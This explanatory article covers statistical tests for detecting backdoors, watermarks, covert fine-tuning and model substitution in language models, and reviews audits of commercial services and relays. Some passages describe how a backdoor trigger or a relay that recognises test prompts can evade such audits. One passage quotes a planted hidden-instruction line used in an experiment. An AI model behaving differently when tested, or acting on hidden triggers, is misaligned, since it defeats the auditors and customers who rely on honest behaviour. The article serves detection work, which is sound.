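# Detecting hidden behaviours in language models with statistical tests against a reference distribution

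## What does it mean to test a model against a reference distribution?

A language model is a program that gives a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. The software that runs it then draws one reply at random according to those probabilities. A hidden behaviour added to the model changes some of these probabilities. It might be a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a particular feature (the trigger); a watermark, a statistical pattern that lets the owner recognise the model's text; or the result of covert fine-tuning, which is extra training that users do not know about. Testing the model against a reference distribution means collecting its replies, comparing them with what the unaltered model would give to the same prompts under the same settings, and calculating how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large.

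### A distribution over replies

A model builds its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole reply y, made of L tokens, to a prompt x is therefore a product:

P(y | x) = P(first token | x) × P(second token | x, first token) × … × P(last token | x, all earlier tokens)

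A model's distribution over replies also depends on the sampling settings. Temperature, for instance, flattens or sharpens the token probabilities before each draw, so the same model has a different distribution at each temperature.

A reference distribution over a language model's replies is too large to write out in full. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) gives a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens for Llama 3, a model family from Meta, and 250 tokens as a common length for long answers. The number of possible replies of that length has 1,278 digits, and every one of them is very improbable, including the ordinary ones. If each of a reply's 250 tokens had an even chance of appearing, the whole reply would have a probability below one in 10^75. A low probability is therefore not in itself a sign of tampering.

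Comparing one reply from each model is hardly better. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* that two single outputs can differ through randomness alone. Suppose that both models answer a certain prompt only "yes" or "no", and that the reference model answers "yes" 50% of the time and the suspect model 60% of the time. If each model is asked once, they disagree half the time. An exact copy of the reference would also disagree with it half the time, so whether the two replies match gives no information about whether the models differ.

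A single reply can prove that the tested model differs from the reference model only if the reference model could never give that reply. A tester who sees only text seldom knows which replies have a probability of exactly zero under the reference model.

### The null hypothesis and the two kinds of error

The test compares the reference distribution, P, with the suspect model's distribution, Q. The null hypothesis, the claim the tester tries to reject, is that Q equals P. In Gao and colleagues' set-up, the tester draws prompts at random from a fixed collection, gets N replies from each model and applies a rule to the replies to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis. The null hypothesis covers only the prompts in that collection.

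The false-alarm rate is the probability that the rule reports a change when there is none. The rule can also miss a change, and its power is the probability that it reports a change of a given kind when one is present.

Suppose the tester collects 100 replies to the yes/no prompt from the suspect model. If Q equals P, the number of yeses averages 50 and is usually within about 5 of that. The tester decides in advance to raise an alarm at 59 or more yeses. An unaltered model reaches 59 in 4.4% of such tests, which is the false-alarm rate. A model that says yes 60% of the time reaches it in 62% of tests, which is the power against that particular change. Raising the threshold to 65 cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.2%, but the power falls to 18%. The only way to improve both at once is to collect more replies. With 1,000 replies and an alarm at 527 yeses, the false-alarm rate stays below 5% and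 the power exceeds 99.9%.

Testers choose what false-alarm rate to tolerate. Gao and colleagues accept 5% in their simulations and 1% when they audit commercial services. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies on catching providers that swap models, allows 10% for any honest provider.

The p-value is calculated from the observed data. If the suspect model gave 60 yeses, the p-value is 0.028, because an unaltered model gives 60 or more with a probability of 2.8%. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the cut-off, by contrast, is fixed as part of the design. They also warn against the most common misreading, which here would be that the model has a 2.8% chance of being unaltered. The p-value is calculated on the assumption that the model is unaltered. To find the probability that this assumption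 is true, one also needs to know how common altered models are. Suppose that one provider in a hundred runs the 60% model and the rest run the unaltered one. In 10,000 audits with the threshold at 59, about 62 of the 100 altered models and 439 of the 9,900 unaltered ones would be flagged, so only about one flagged model in eight would be altered.

### Total variation distance and the mixture model

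A test gives a verdict, and a distance gives the size of the change. The total variation distance d(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, give the equivalent formula:

d(P, Q) = ½ × the sum over all replies y of |P(y) − Q(y)|

For the yes/no prompt this is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, the same as the gap in the probability of "yes". The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no reply. Because raising the alarm is itself an event, the power of a test on a single reply can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most d, or 10 percentage points in the example. Engineers more often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit and becomes infinite if one model can give a reply that the other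 cannot.

Many hidden behaviours act on only some of the replies. Let C be the added component, that is, the hidden behaviour's own distribution over replies, and let w be its mixing weight, the share of replies that come from it. Then

Q = (1 − w)P + wC

*API-TAIL* studies a case where this formula describes how the system actually works. A provider sends each request to a cheaper substitute model with some fixed probability and otherwise to the advertised model, a practice the paper calls "invisible in any single response". *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) uses the formula purely as a description, splitting one model's distribution into a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part, although no mechanism inside the model selects between them.

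Subtracting P from both sides gives Q − P = w(C − P). The same holds for each reply separately, so |Q(y) − P(y)| = w|C(y) − P(y)|, and adding up over all replies and halving yields

d(P, Q) = w × d(P, C)

Since no distance exceeds 1, d(P, Q) is at most w. A component that produces 1% of the replies therefore cannot change the probability of any event by more than one percentage point, however unusual its replies are. If its replies closely resemble the reference model's, the distance is even smaller.

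The suspect model in the example could be a mixture with w = 0.2 and a component that always answers "yes", since 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100% = 60%. Here d(P, C) is 0.5, and 0.2 × 0.5 gives the 0.1 from before. A mixture with w = 0.25 and a component that answers "yes" 90% of the time also gives 60%, and we cannot tell from the replies to this one prompt which mixture is correct. But w must be at least 0.2, because with a smaller w even a component that always answers "yes" could not raise the figure to 60%.

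### Random components and triggers

So far we have assumed that the component fires at random, with the same probability w on every prompt. With a backdoor, w depends on the prompt, and is near 1 on the few prompts that contain the trigger and 0 on the rest.

A backdoor and a random component can look alike when averaged over many prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, and the backdoor's replies to it are nothing like the reference model's, the average distance is about 0.0001. A random component with w = 0.0001 and replies that are just as different has the same average. A tester can look for the random component by repeating a single prompt, since each reply has the same small chance of coming from C. Repeating a prompt helps find the backdoor only if the prompt contains the trigger, because Q equals P exactly on every other prompt. Once the tester finds a prompt with the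 trigger, a few repetitions can be enough. If the trigger made the model always answer "yes" to the yes/no prompt, five replies would give a p-value of 1/32, about 3%.

Price and colleagues use a formal analogue of a backdoor trigger in one of their proofs. They construct pairs of models that may differ in their next token only after one hidden string. Until the tester queries that exact string, the answers contain no information about whether the models differ there, even if the tester can read exact probabilities. The hidden string is in one respect easier to find than a real trigger, because the models' own output leads to it token by token. A real trigger sits in the user's input, and replies to ordinary prompts need not contain any clue to it.

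### What testers can see

A tester's means depend on access, which comes in roughly four levels.

| Access | What the tester gets | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Generated text | Complete replies to chosen prompts | Comparing samples of replies |
| Prefix queries | The next token after any text the tester chooses | Sampling again and again at one point in a reply |
| Log-probabilities | The logarithms of token probabilities, often for the likeliest tokens only | Measuring small shifts that would take many replies to show up in text |
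| Weights | The model itself | Computing the probability of any reply and inspecting the model's inner workings |

The middle rows overlap in practice because some services return log-probabilities in response to a prefix query. These values can vary for the same prompt, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports they did in August 2025 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 service.

Writers on auditing often describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but they define grey-box access differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) counts token probabilities as grey-box access, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has the logs, prompts and tool records of a deployed system but not the model's weights. It is safer to state which data the auditor has than to rely on these labels.

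Testing is easiest for developers, because a developer who compares two builds of a model has the weights of both. The developer can check, for example, whether new serving software changes the replies. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) compares a baseline model with the current one in this way, and proposes the same test for outside auditors.

An outside auditor might want to know whether the model in service is still the one that was certified. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators can often only send prompts and read the output, and that two of them, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those evaluators were testing for dangerous capabilities, but an auditor running a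 distribution test would face the same limits.

The customer has the least access. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider may advertise one model and serve another, while the customer sees only the text that comes back. But the customer can have more access to P than to Q. If the advertised model's weights are public, the customer can run it locally and compute exact probabilities under P, while still seeing only text from Q. *API-TAIL* uses this setup.

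### What a verdict means

Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that Q differs from P, but not that the difference is malicious or even intentional. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering four Llama models and found that 11 of them differed from the weights Meta had released. The causes they consider include watermarks, fine-tuning, quantization (storing the weights at lower precision to save money) and mistakes in the decoding settings.

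Innocent differences can be very large. Price and colleagues ran identical weights of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. On their reference prompt, with replies of 500 tokens, the total variation distance was 0.586. An added component would have to write at least 58.6% of the replies to move a distribution that far. The figure depends on the conditions, and rescoring the same replies in batches of another size lowered it to 0.363 or 0.423, but it shows that a large distance is not good evidence of a hidden behaviour by itself. As Greenland and colleagues point out, a small p-value does not identify which assumption is wrong. It may be the assumption that the tester's copy of P matches what an honest service would run. With enough replies, even a trivial difference yields a tiny p-value, which is a good reason to report the distance as well.

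Failing to reject does not show that Q equals P. A suspect model that answers "yes" exactly 50 times in 100 appears to match the reference, but the 95% confidence interval for its true rate still runs from about 40% to 60%, so the 60% model is at the edge of what the data exclude. The result also depends on which features of the replies the test compares. Rauba and colleagues, whose test measures similarity of meaning, state that the text may still differ in other ways when the result is negative.

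*API-TAIL* reports an experiment in which 10% of the replies came from Qwen3.6-27B, the predecessor of the advertised Qwen3.8-27B. With 200 requests, the audit raised an alarm in 69% of trials when an outside provider had served the older model, but in fewer than 1% when the developer's own platform had served it. In the latter case, doubling the number of requests did not help.

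## How do tests that see only generated text work?

Tests that use only generated text compare replies with each other. A customer who receives only text cannot look up the probability of a reply, or estimate it by counting, because most long replies never occur twice. If the suspect model's distribution Q equals the reference distribution P, a suspect reply and a reference reply should be as similar, on average, as two reference replies. The tests differ mainly in how they measure similarity.

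### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues call their 2024 method Model Equality Testing. The tester draws the prompts, collects N replies from each model, and uses a function called a kernel to score how similar each pair of replies is. The kernel that worked best in their experiments counts the positions where two replies to the same prompt have the same token. It gives replies to different prompts a score of zero.

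The scores go into a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = mean score within the reference sample + mean score within the suspect sample − 2 × mean score between the samples

If Q equals P, all three means have the same expected value and the formula gives zero on average. If the models differ in a way the kernel can detect, replies from the same model match more often than replies from different models, and the MMD tends to be positive, though in a small sample it can be negative by chance.

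The MMD has no natural scale, so the tester has to find out which values chance alone produces. One way is to draw two samples from the reference model, compute the MMD between them, and repeat this a thousand times, but that requires a great many replies. A permutation test reuses the replies already collected. If Q equals P, chance alone determines which replies are labelled "suspect". The tester therefore pools all the replies, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, computes the MMD again, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the proportion of splits that give an MMD at least as large as the one observed.

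### A worked example

Suppose that there is one prompt and that every reply has three tokens. The reference model gives "the cat sat" and "the cat ran". The suspect model gives "the dog sat" and "a dog ran". Counting matching positions gives these scores:

| | the cat ran | the dog sat | a dog ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| **the cat sat** | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **the cat ran** | | 1 | 1 |
| **the dog sat** | | | 1 |

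The two reference replies have a score of 2 with each other, and the two suspect replies have a score of 1 with each other. The four scores between a reference reply and a suspect reply are 2, 0, 1 and 1, with a mean of 1. So the MMD is 2 + 1 − 2 × 1 = 1.

There are only three ways to divide four replies into two pairs:

| One group | Other group | Scores within groups | Mean score between groups | MMD |
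|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cat sat, the cat ran | the dog sat, a dog ran | 2 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the cat sat, the dog sat | the cat ran, a dog ran | 2 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the cat sat, a dog ran | the cat ran, the dog sat | 0 and 1 | 1.5 | −2 |

Sorting the replies by their last word gives the same MMD as sorting them by model. Two of the three splits reach the observed value, so p = 2/3 and the tester can conclude nothing.

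With two replies from each model, the p-value can't fall below 1/3, even if a human reader would find it obvious that one model writes about cats and the other about dogs. Three replies from each model allow ten splits and a smallest p-value of 10%. Four allow 35 splits and a smallest p-value of 2.9%, so a single-prompt test at the 5% level needs at least four replies from each model to be able to reject the null hypothesis.

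Real audits involve hundreds of replies, which can be split in too many ways to list, so testers try a random selection of splits, often 1,000. Rauba and colleagues also count the observed split, so the p-value is never exactly zero.

### The choice of kernel

For whole distributions rather than samples, the position-matching kernel gives

MMD(P, Q) = the sum over positions i and tokens v of (Pᵢ(v) − Qᵢ(v))²

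where Pᵢ(v) is the probability that the reference model's reply has token v at position i. The formula depends only on how common each token is at each position, and not on which tokens occur together. Suppose that P gives "the cat sat" and "a dog ran" half the time each, while Q gives "the dog sat" and "a cat ran" half the time each. The two models have no reply in common, so their total variation distance is 1. Yet every word is equally common at every position, and the MMD is zero. No number of samples would reveal the difference.

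Two other kernels avoid this blind spot because, with enough data, they separate any two different distributions. The exact-match kernel scores 1 if two replies are identical and 0 otherwise. The all-substrings kernel counts how often each string of tokens occurs in each reply, multiplies the two counts, and adds up the products over all strings.

The exact-match kernel can need a lot of data before it has enough. In the example with cats and dogs, no two replies are identical, so the kernel gives an MMD of zero for every split and a p-value of 1. Gao and colleagues found a similar problem with real models. In one comparison on prompts from Wikipedia, with ten replies per prompt, the exact-match kernel detected a watermark in 4% of trials, while the position-matching kernel detected it in all of them. The exact-match kernel did better on coding prompts, with 46%, presumably because models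 give identical replies more often when the task allows less variation. The all-substrings kernel was so slow that the team ran 20 simulations for each power estimate instead of 100.

Gao and colleagues tried a kernel that tolerates inserted words by counting the edits needed to turn one reply into the other, but it detected the watermark on Llama 3 8B in only 14% of trials. Comparing fixed positions worked better, even though one extra word at the start of a reply shifts everything after it. This seems to be because it extracts some information from nearly every pair of replies. It still relies on the hidden change altering the frequencies of single tokens, and a guarantee against every possible change would take vastly more samples.

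### What the simulations found

Gao and colleagues measured power on models they had altered. They asked each model to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages for up to 50 tokens, and collected about 10 replies per prompt, or 250 in all. The reference was the model at full 32-bit precision. The altered versions either had a watermark or stored their weights in 4, 8 or 16 bits. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the median power across these changes was 77.4%.

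The median hides a wide spread, as these detection rates show:

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Unaltered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

For Gemma 2 9B with 8-bit weights, the test did no better than on the unaltered model. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B are closely related, but 8-bit weights were easy to detect in one and almost undetectable in the other. A tester therefore can't assume that the test will have the same power on a different model.

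The test was also weak at detecting 16-bit (half-precision) weights. Its power rose only slowly as the number of replies per prompt increased to 100, while other two-sample tests eventually reached full power. This suggests that half precision changes the replies in ways that token frequencies at single positions capture poorly. The weakness may not matter much in practice, because half precision is a normal way to run a model and few customers would object to it.

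The fine-tuning experiment bears more directly on hidden behaviours. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of computer code, then tested it with the unrelated Wikipedia prompts. After one pass through the examples, or 42 small updates to the weights, the test detected the change more than half the time. Training on Wikipedia text was easier to detect. So a tester may not need to guess what the covert training was about. But this ordinary fine-tuning made no attempt to keep other behaviour fixed, so the result does not show that the test would detect a backdoor designed to have no effect without its trigger.

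Replacing the whole model is the easiest change to detect. Among 13 models from several developers, the test distinguished every pair with 100% power, except some pairs within the Llama family, where power was around 75%. The test compared characters instead of tokens because different models divide text into tokens differently, and this made detection harder. With characters, its power to detect a watermark on Llama 3 8B fell to 62%, but using 50 replies per prompt instead of 10 brought it back to 100%. Using more prompts, with ten replies to each, also raised the power.

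### The audit of summer 2024

In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 commercial services failed: all four Llama models at Perplexity, all four at Amazon Bedrock, two at Groq and one at Fireworks. The services may have changed since. To avoid penalising providers for using half precision, Gao and colleagues flagged a service only if its replies differed significantly from those of both the full-precision and the half-precision model. They also repeated each test on ten samples and required at least half of the repeats to show a significant difference. The most expensive of the three prompt sets cost $0.93 to run at the most expensive service, and all three together cost less than two cents at the cheapest.

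Some of the differences were large. On the Wikipedia prompts, the MMD between Perplexity's Llama 3 8B and Meta's weights was 0.03, about the same as between Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the MMD is only a rough guide to quality. On coding prompts, it accounted for about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two versions, and some services that deviated from the reference scored higher than it did.

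Gao and colleagues ran the same audit on copies of the models that they had altered themselves. It detected 4-bit weights every time, but it detected a watermark in only 6% to 50% of runs, depending on the model. On the two smaller models, it detected 8-bit weights in 0% and 12% of runs. For the 20 services that passed, the audit is therefore good evidence that they didn't use 4-bit weights but poor evidence that they didn't use a watermark. The audit misses some changes partly because it flags a service only if it differs from two references at once, which protects honest providers but reduces the test's power.

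### Quantized and part-time substitutes

A provider can try to hide a substitution by using the substitute only some of the time. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* tested this in 2025, again with 25 Wikipedia prompts, 50-token replies and a 5% false-alarm rate. The substitute was an 8-bit version of the advertised model. For smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20%, and was usually close to 5%, even when every reply came from the substitute. For larger models, the test detected full substitution well, but when the substitute wrote only 20% of the replies, power fell to about 5%, no better than raising alarms at random.

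The mixture formula explains why the decline is so steep. Every difference in token frequency shrinks by the factor w, and the MMD adds up squared differences, so

MMD(P, Q) = w² × MMD(P, C)

At w = 0.2 the signal is 4% of what full substitution would produce. The chance variation in the MMD is roughly inversely proportional to the number of replies, so the tester would need about 25 times as many replies to regain the lost power.

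Simpler checks do not detect what these tests miss. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* trained text classifiers on 10,000 replies from each version of a model to tell the original from its 8-bit copies. The classifiers were right 49% to 52% of the time, about as often as guessing would be. A classifier judges one text at a time, while the MMD pools hundreds, which may be why the MMD can still succeed on the larger models. Asking a model what it is reveals at most its family and developer, and a hidden instruction can change even that answer.

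Turning off the randomness is not enough either. Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the likeliest token, but over 100 prompts, replies from various services never exactly matched those from a local copy of the model. This is probably because hardware and software differ, so even a faithful service may fail an exact-match test. Benchmark scores are too coarse to separate some versions of a model. For example, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. A provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

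The paper's preferred remedy is a trusted execution environment, hardware that lets a customer verify which program and weights are running. In a trial with Llama 3 8B and 64 simultaneous requests, using one reduced the number of tokens per second by less than 3%. However, it requires the provider's cooperation, which a dishonest provider has little reason to give.

### Comparing features of the text

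Instead of comparing replies in pairs, a tester can reduce each one to a number, such as its length, and compare the distributions of that number. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, do this with features including word count, the proportion of long words, variety of vocabulary and a dictionary-based score for positive or negative sentiment. They compare the distributions with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose statistic is

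D = the largest gap, over all values x, between the share of reference texts with a value of at most x and the share of suspect texts with a value of at most x

For instance, if 30% of the reference texts and 45% of the suspect texts have at most 100 words, D is at least 0.15. The test responds to changes in spread and shape as well as in the average. Since "the reply has at most 100 words" is an event, a component with mixing weight w can create a true gap of at most w.

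Dima and colleagues tested how small a change they could detect by mixing texts from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 with texts from its replacement, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. They compared collections in which the replacement's share differed by a fixed number of percentage points. With 11,000 texts in each collection, a test on word count distinguished 97% of the pairs that differed by 3 points and none that differed by 2. With 22,000 texts, it distinguished 84% of the pairs that differed by 2 points and none that differed by 1. The sample size largely explains the last result, because with 22,000 texts in each collection the test needs a gap of about 0.013 between the word-count distributions to reach the 5% level, and a difference of one percentage point cannot create a true gap above 0.01.

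These figures are probably too favourable, for two reasons. The replacement model wrote much longer texts, averaging about 284 tokens against 107, which makes word count an unusually good feature for this pair. The collections also seem to have had many texts in common. Dima and colleagues compared independent samples of 11,000 texts from the same model and found gaps of 0.008 to 0.015 in a measure of how predictable the text is. Their mixtures of 22,000 texts that differed by 1 point had gaps of only 0.003 and 0.004, smaller than chance alone would be expected to produce between independent samples. An audit with fresh samples would have more noise and would sometimes miss a 3% change.

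A tester rarely knows in advance which feature a hidden behaviour will affect, but testing many features and reporting the smallest p-value would produce too many false alarms. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, so with ten features and a 5% false-alarm rate, a feature's p-value must be below 0.5%. Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the p-values, which is valid if the features are independent. Both methods detected differences of 4 points with 11,000 texts and 3 points with 22,000. Testing word count alone did slightly better, but it requires the tester to have chosen that feature beforehand.

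Dima and colleagues also tried the method on a hidden instruction. They had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 fictional book reviews with an ordinary system prompt (the standing instruction that a service puts before the user's message). They then added the line "Ignore the following: You are the darkest and saddest LLM ever" and generated 3,000 more. A reader would have trouble telling the two sets apart, but the average sentiment score fell from 0.58 to 0.42, and the p-value was about 5 × 10⁻²⁶. A line about the "brightest and happiest" model also lowered the average, to 0.48. The test reliably detected a change, but in this second case the direction of the change would have suggested the wrong instruction.

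### Comparing meanings

Rauba and colleagues argue that an audit should often compare what replies mean. They give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", which have similar meanings but no word in the same position. Their method passes each reply through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two replies is the cosine of the angle between their lists.

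The tester collects k replies from each model and computes two sets of similarities. The first set compares every pair of reference replies, which shows how much the reference model's replies vary. The second compares every reference reply with every suspect reply. The test statistic is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of the two sets. To calculate it, the tester averages the two distributions, takes the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each from that average, and averages the two results. This statistic compares the whole distributions of similarities, whereas the MMD compares mean similarities.

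The p-value again comes from permutation. Rauba and colleagues shuffle the replies and recompute every similarity. Shuffling the similarities directly would give wrong p-values, because each reply contributes to many of them, so they are not independent.

Most of their experiments change the prompt and keep the model fixed. In one, they asked a healthcare question with and without an instruction to play a role. GPT-4's answers changed significantly when the role was a comedian, with a divergence of 0.32, but not when it was a medical role such as doctor or nurse. The divergence is never negative and random variation pushes it up, so a value above zero means little without the p-value. For GPT-4, values as high as 0.27 were not significant.

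They also compared other language models with GPT-4 on a fixed prompt, and only SmolLM and Llama 3.1 differed significantly. Position matching separated GPT models from other developers' models every time, although it used 250 replies over 25 prompts. A test that ignores wording is right for checking whether a customer would get different advice, but poor for finding a watermark, which changes the choice of words and is meant to preserve the meaning. The outcome also depends on the embedding model, and Rauba and colleagues found that changes were harder to detect when the prompt was long.

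### A low-cost test for relay services

Many customers now reach models through relays, companies that resell access to many developers' models through a single interface. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test for relays. The test uses questions with very few possible answers, which avoids the difficulty of comparing long texts.

The test consists of five prompts, two in Chinese and three in English, which ask the model to choose from a short list of items such as letters, numbers or colours. Models are bad at choosing at random, and each favours different items. The auditor sends each prompt to the developer's official service 1,000 times and stores the counts. To audit the relay, the auditor then sends it each prompt 50 times, for a total of 250 requests. Replies that do not follow the instructions are counted as a separate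 category, because such failures are also characteristic of a model.

For each prompt, the auditor compares the counts with Pearson's chi-squared test, which adds up (observed count − expected count)² / expected count for each distinct answer from each service. The expected counts are calculated as if both services had the same distribution. Suppose the official model answers "7" in 600 of 1,000 replies and the relay does so in 20 of 50. The statistic is then 7.9, and the p-value is 0.005.

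The Cauchy combination test then merges the five p-values:

T = the average of tan(π × (½ − p)) over the five prompts

combined p-value = ½ − arctan(T)/π

A p-value of 0.5 adds nothing to T, while a very small one adds a large number. If one prompt gives 0.005 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.025, so a single revealing prompt can be enough to reject at the 5% level. But the formula is symmetrical, so a prompt with a p-value of 0.995 would completely cancel the revealing one.

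Miao and colleagues tried the test on 16 models from 10 families, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. They substituted each model for each of the others, for 240 combinations, and ran 1,000 audits of each combination. For most combinations, the average p-value was between 0.001 and 0.0001. The hardest substitution to detect was Tencent's Hy3 for GLM-5.3, with an average p-value of about 0.005. For the four models whose costs they analysed, each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus a one-time cost of between $0.06 and $0.96 to collect the reference answers.

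For the same four models, the audit reached the right verdict in more than 99.5% of cases. This figure averages one honest case with 15 substitutions, so a test that always raised the alarm would score 94%. A score above 99.5% means that the test missed fewer than 1% of the substitutions, but its false-alarm rate for an honest relay could still be as high as 8%.

All 16 are separately released models, so these rates do not apply to a quantized or covertly fine-tuned copy of one of them. The test can also raise an alarm when the model is the same but its settings differ. Miao and colleagues changed the settings in 26 ways, such as adding a neutral system prompt or asking for answers in a particular format. Some minor changes led to frequent alarms for GPT-6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek Flash, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of the time after every minor change. With DeepSeek Flash,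 moderate changes such as an instruction to answer directly led to an alarm in at least 99% of audits. Yet some drastic changes never raised an alarm with Claude or DeepSeek. An alarm might therefore come from a cheaper model, a hidden instruction or a harmless default setting.

If the relay mixes two models, the auditor can also estimate the mixing weight from the stored counts. Given a list of candidate substitutes, the auditor looks for the candidate C and weight w for which (1 − w)P + wC best fits the relay's answers. In simulations with an even mixture, the typical error in w was 0.06 with 50 replies per prompt and 0.03 with 200. With 500 replies, it was below 0.02 for every mixture shown. These simulations drew answers from the stored counts, always included the true substitute on the list, and used the same w for every prompt. Miao and colleagues have not yet tested this method on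 a live relay that mixes models.

A real relay could also behave differently when it is under test. Fifty identical requests to pick a colour are easy to recognise, and the relay could send those to the advertised model and everything else to the cheap one. Combining the p-values from the five prompts helps if the relay recognises only some of them. If it recognises all five, the auditor is comparing the advertised model with itself and can't detect the substitution.

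## What do token probabilities add to a test?

A tester with the reference model's token probabilities can calculate how likely that model was to write a given reply, even a long one that is unlikely to occur twice. How much this helps depends on whether the tester also has the suspect model's probabilities, and on whether they know which random numbers the server used.

### The likelihood ratio

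If the tester knows the probability of every reply y under both models, the best evidence for choosing between them is the likelihood ratio, Q(y)/P(y). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), a test that raises the alarm when this ratio exceeds a threshold has the most power of any test with the same or a lower false-alarm rate.

The probability of a reply is a product over its tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum over tokens. Here is an example with five tokens:

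| Token | P | Q | Q/P | log(Q/P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.095 |
| suggest | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.223 |
| drinking | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1.05 | 0.049 |
| green | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.20 | 0.182 |
| tea | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.95 | −0.051 |
| **Whole reply** | 0.0032 | 0.0053 | 1.65 | 0.498 |

No token's probability differs by more than 0.05 between P and Q, yet the whole reply is 1.65 times as probable under Q. The log ratios of separate replies also add, so ten replies like this one would total 4.98, a ratio of about 146. An unaltered model produces a ratio of 20 or more in at most 5% of tests, so 146 would be strong evidence against P. Real replies vary, and some replies sampled from Q will be more probable under P, as the last token is here.

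For a mixture, the ratio is 1 − w + w × C(y)/P(y). With w = 0.01, a reply that the added component never produces has a ratio of 0.99 and provides little evidence. A reply that is 10,000 times as probable under the component as under the reference has a ratio of about 101. A few replies can therefore provide nearly all the evidence, whereas a test based on averages dilutes them with the other 99%.

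But C is usually unknown to the tester. Miao and colleagues can calculate the likelihood of a mixture because they have a list of candidate substitutes, but nobody has such a list for every possible backdoor. If a service returns log-probabilities, the tester can compare their averages directly, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* does for the first token. Otherwise, the tester can use only the reference model's probabilities.

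### Ranking replies under the reference model

The probability of a reply under P means little by itself, because it depends on the reply's length and on how open the question is. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares each suspect reply with reference replies to the same prompt.

The test by Zhu and colleagues gives each reply a score called the log-rank. At each position in the reply, the tester ranks the vocabulary from most to least probable under the reference model and notes the rank of the token that appears there. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks. A reply whose tokens ranked 1, 1, 3, 1 and 2 scores (0 + 0 + 1.10 + 0 + 0.69)/5 = 0.36. Zhu and colleagues also tried four other scores, including the reply's log-probability, but the log-rank was best at separating original models from altered ones.

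The tester sends each prompt to the suspect once and to a local reference model 100 times. The rank r is the share of reference replies that score lower than the suspect's reply, with ties broken at random. If 80 score lower and 10 tie, r is a random number between 0.80 and 0.90. If Q equals P, the suspect's reply comes from the same distribution as the reference replies, so r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

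Across many prompts, the ranks of an unaltered model should therefore spread out evenly. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far n ranks, sorted from r₁ to rₙ, depart from even spacing:

ω² = 1/(12n) + the sum over i of ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

Ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give a Cramér–von Mises statistic of 0.02, while ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61. At the 5% level, the test rejects when the statistic is above roughly 0.45, so it rejects only the second set.

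Zhu and colleagues measured power with 100 prompts from real ChatGPT users and replies of up to 30 tokens. They varied the mixing weight w from 0 to 1 and reported the average power over that range, so a test that only raised false alarms would score 0.05. As a rough guide, a test whose power jumped from 0 to 1 at w = 0.11 would score 0.89.

| Alteration | Model | Rank test | Position matching |
|---|---|---|---|
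| 4-bit weights | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral 7B | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 8-bit weights | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| | Mistral 7B | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Hidden jailbreak instruction | Mistral 7B | 0.89–0.90 | 0.77–0.80 |
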